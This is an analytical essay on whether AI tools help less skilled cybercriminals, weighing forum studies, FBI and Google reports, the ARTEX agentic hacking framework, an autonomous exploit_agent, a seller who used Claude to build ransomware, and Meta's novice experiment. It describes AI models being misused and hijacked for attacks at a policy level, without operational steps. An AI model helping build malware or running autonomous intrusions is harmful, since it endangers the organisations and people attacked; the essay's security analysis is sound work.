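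No AI company can cut off a criminal who uses a downloaded model, because the developer cannot recall the copies and does not see the requests. The criminal still needs computers to run the model, and a hosting company can shut those down if it learns what they are doing. Hultquist described criminals and state-backed groups who avoid paying for computers by installing their own models on victims' cloud servers. Companies that run their own models can also become targets. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reported that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. In these cases the victim can shut the intruders out of the server, but they can copy a downloaded model to another server and continue.

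## Whether the tools help less skilled criminals

GTIG wrote that forum tools were "lowering the barrier to entry" for less sophisticated criminals. This could mean that novices can now commit crimes that were beyond them, that existing criminals work faster, or that more people take up crime. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a ransomware gang could halve its programming time without adding members, and a newcomer could subscribe to WormGPT but never get a working program out of it.

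Google uses the phrase "barrier to entry" loosely. In May 2026, it wrote that AI help with research and troubleshooting lowers "the barrier to entry for complex, multi-stage operations" and lets hackers concentrate on strategy. This help mainly benefits people who already run such operations.

Researchers could show that the tools make novices more capable by testing beginners with and without them, or by finding a criminal who clearly could not have done the work alone. To show that criminals work faster, they would need to time the same job with and without AI. Showing that more people are entering cybercrime is hardest, because it requires counting offenders, especially first-time ones, over several years.

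Official statistics mostly count victims. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, about 2% of the total, and losses from AI-enabled fraud exceeded $893 million. One fraudster could account for hundreds of those complaints. The center's annual report had a section on AI for the first time, so there is no earlier one for comparison.

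### Forum discussions

Buying access to AI seems to be easier than using it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes API keys and chatbots for sale across the forums in 2026, along with a "knowledge gap" among forum users, who asked one another for help with everything from basic setup to using AI in a crime. Since January, Sophos' researchers had also seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who would run AI on someone else's behalf. Several people known for recruiting programmers and other specialists advertised for prompt engineers.

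AI has not removed the need for skill if criminals have to hire someone to operate it. The beginners' questions are consistent with new people arriving, but beginners asked for help on these forums long before ChatGPT, and Sophos gives no earlier count for comparison.

Some forum members worried that AI would take work from people who write malware and scripts for hire. If they are right, an unskilled criminal may be able to hire a programmer for less, without using an AI tool. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, found some sign of this. Many forum users reported in 2026 that prices for software work were dropping.

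The Cambridge study draws on far more conversations than Sophos' article. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for terms such as "LLM" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, two researchers analysed 3,203 of them, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the search to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads.

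Researchers found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used criminal chatbots to learn or to build working tools. Most people who discussed these products wanted free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code needed an expert to fix it. People who could already program found mainstream chatbots useful for saving time, mostly on ordinary code.

Even those reports of saved time need some caution, because people judge their own productivity badly. The researchers cite a trial from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence of how people misjudge their productivity than of what AI can do now.

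The researchers also had an AI model label the threads, but they did not use its count of discussions about AI helping someone overcome a barrier. The model marked 106 such threads, about one in a thousand, but when the researchers checked its labels by hand, nearly all the specific categories were wrong.

Novices may have had little success partly because the technical barrier was already low. They could buy or download other people's scripts, so they had little reason to use a chatbot to write new ones. The harder parts were often finding victims, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into cash. AI made more difference to spam websites, social-media bots and romance scams, which need little programming, though few people seemed to earn a steady income from these either.

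Forum users widely adopted Claude for coding from January 2026. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful, while other users said they had finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. The second complaint fits the researchers' conclusion less well. If some of those users could not have finished the software without AI, then AI did help them overcome a lack of technical skill, and their remaining problem was commercial.

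The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Professional gangs may talk elsewhere, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues respond that real success would have produced a visible trade in guides and add-ons, as earlier innovations did. Their argument is good for methods people can sell, but weaker for free software on GitHub.

### Who used AI, and which AI

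Individual cases can show things that forum users don't discuss. The table lists five cases with some information about both the user and the AI.

| Case | Who used the AI | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for sale, August 2025 | A seller with limited technical skill | Claude, a mainstream model |
| Planned mass attack, May 2026 | "Prominent" criminals | An unidentified model, probably not Gemini |
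| Attacks on French websites, November 2026 | Russian-speaking operators | Their own framework, connected to several existing models |
| Compromise of ConnectWise's backup service, 2026 | An established Chinese group | ARTEX, openly published software |
| Thefts from South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | Financially motivated attackers of unknown skill | ARTEX |

The ransomware seller is the best evidence that AI can give someone a new ability. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in August 2025 that the seller had used Claude to develop several versions and offered them on forums for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that the seller could not have built essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude's help. Anthropic could see the seller's requests to Claude, which are much better evidence of what the seller didn't know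 than the finished malware would be.

This case also reverses the pattern GTIG described, because the seller used a mainstream model to make ransomware to sell on forums instead of buying an AI tool there. The customers were buying ordinary ransomware, which forums had offered for years, so AI lowered the barrier to becoming a supplier more than to becoming an attacker.

The criminals in Google's May 2026 case were not beginners. Google described them as prominent and found that they were planning together to attack many targets through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check on a widely used administration tool. Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

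This went beyond the tools in GTIG's 2025 table, which only helped buyers look for known flaws. Google had high confidence that AI had helped find and exploit the new flaw. The signs it listed include tutorial-like explanations in the code and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that AI wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code.

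GTIG's September report included a credential-theft campaign that took less than six hours to build and launch. That is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show whether the people behind the campaign had the skill to run it without AI. If they didn't, the campaign would also be evidence that AI helps less skilled criminals.

In November, GTIG reported a more automated operation. Markovic (2026) writes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that analysts discovered an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which turned newly released software patches into attacks and launched them without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the whole intrusion as automated, but the GTIG statement he quotes covers only finding and exploiting flaws. People still had to build the system and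 supply it with models, which suggests some programming ability, although AI may have helped with that too.

GTIG also saw financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using openly published frameworks, including CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. It expects this use to grow because the frameworks have a "low barrier to entry", a phrase it had used a year earlier about products sold on forums. But Markovic quotes its finding that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new problem is speed and scale.

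A beginner relying on AI alone may not get far in writing exploits. On 21 October, two flaws in the programming language PHP became public along with their fixes. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and AI had probably written them. More people may now be trying to write exploits, but a broken one is of little use to an attacker who can't tell that it doesn't work.

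### ARTEX

ARTEX has become the usual example of hacking without skill. It is an agentic framework for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. A Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 released it free on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). ARTEX contains no AI model, so users must connect one. Attackers were using it by August.

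The FBI said in a 13 November alert that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control or close to it, in less than three hours.

Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert's account of two campaigns. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In the other campaign, the compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' accounts.

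These campaigns show that ARTEX works in serious attacks, but not that beginners carried them out. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) links to an analysis in which Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise compromise to Storm-0940, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft had already described in 2024. The three-hour figure also comes from Microsoft, so it may reflect what experienced hackers can do with ARTEX. It doesn't establish how long a beginner would take, or whether a beginner would get in at all.

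On 8 October, Autumn-27 announced that the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source, and denied any connection with the attacks. The public code disappeared from GitHub at about the same time, but people had already copied it. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions. An English translation removed one obstacle for people who could not use the Chinese original. There was also a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO, but neither the FBI nor Google named its seller.

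Some users may have been inexperienced. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet, which is careless if the owner is committing crimes. People also downloaded one ready-made copy about 9,000 times, presumably without noticing that it contained a backdoor giving outsiders control of their computers. But some of these users may have been researchers or legitimate testers, and carelessness is not a reliable sign of a beginner, since the operators of exploit_agent also left their server exposed.

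A beginner could get ARTEX for free, so its availability depends little on the market for branded chatbots. The trade in stolen access to AI models may matter more, because ARTEX users have to supply their own model. If forum sellers are helping beginners use these frameworks, they are probably doing so by making the models affordable.

### An experiment with novices

Meta ran a controlled experiment in 2024 as part of its safety testing of Llama 3, and published the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 novices. Each attempted one hacking exercise using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no statistically significant improvement in either group.

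The experiment had only 31 novices, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. They worked at a technology company and probably knew more about computers than a typical forum beginner. Everyone used the AI second, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, but there was still no clear improvement. The biggest limitation is that the experiment tested Llama 3, an older chatbot that gave advice, whereas ARTEX and similar frameworks use much stronger models and carry out the steps themselves.

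Lin and colleagues' tests of criminal chatbots don't show whether the tools help less skilled criminals, because they measured the chatbots' output when researchers used them. A better experiment would give some beginners a forum chatbot, others a mainstream model and others an agentic framework. A comparison group should work without AI, using the internet and the ready-made scripts that criminals already share. Without that group, the experiment could credit AI for things beginners could already do with a free download.

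### How much skill is still necessary

Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike argues that these frameworks supply the ability to hack. "Now you only need the intent to be successful", he told ABC News. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) is headlined "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", though it also promotes Google's own defences. The FBI's 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

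Even some people who make this case emphasize speed more than new abilities. Meyers told ABC News that the AI systems had found no new kinds of weakness and were doing what people would do, only faster and against more targets. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian joked that even a grandmother without a laptop could use ARTEX, but he also said the main difference it had made was speed.

The best objection to Meyers's claim is that someone has to notice when the AI goes wrong. Cisco Talos accepts in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that frameworks like ARTEX lower the skill threshold. But in another article, Talos warned that AI still needs skilled instruction and supervision, and that low-skilled criminals may struggle to step in when it makes mistakes. GTIG also found that the current frameworks leave traces that make attacks easier to catch. Experienced hackers might be better at reducing those traces,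 since a beginner might not know they exist.

The tools' limitations protect defenders less than they seem to. A beginner who attacks thousands of organisations can fail at nearly all of them and still do damage, and a noisy intrusion succeeds if it finishes before anyone responds. The tools will also probably need less supervision as models improve, and GTIG expects less human involvement and more stealth.

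*ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares ARTEX with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which attackers also adopted from legitimate testers, though more slowly. Sceptics can point out that those toolkits saved hackers from writing their own code but did not make everyone a hacker. However, their users generally had to decide what to do next, and agentic frameworks can take over many of those decisions. The comparison is therefore a better reason to expect rapid adoption than to expect that novices will gain little.

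Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, and their evidence is strong for the period it covers, but that period ends on 10 July 2026, 16 days before ARTEX was released. They could reply that comparable frameworks already existed. Google's May report described a suspected Chinese group using HexStrike AI against a Japanese technology company, while people on the forums were still using agents mostly for routine administration and bots. This suggests that beginners succeed with a tool some time after experienced hackers adopt it. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) is consistent with this, describing the hackers who were starting to use agents in September as "forward leaning".

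This evidence doesn't establish whether more people are becoming cybercriminals. The 1,600 exposed ARTEX panels are the closest thing to a head count, but one person can run several, and state-backed groups and longstanding criminals use ARTEX too. Police records would be more useful if investigators noted whether each suspect was new to cybercrime and what they had asked an AI to do. They could then begin to distinguish beginners who had gained an ability from experienced criminals who had saved time.
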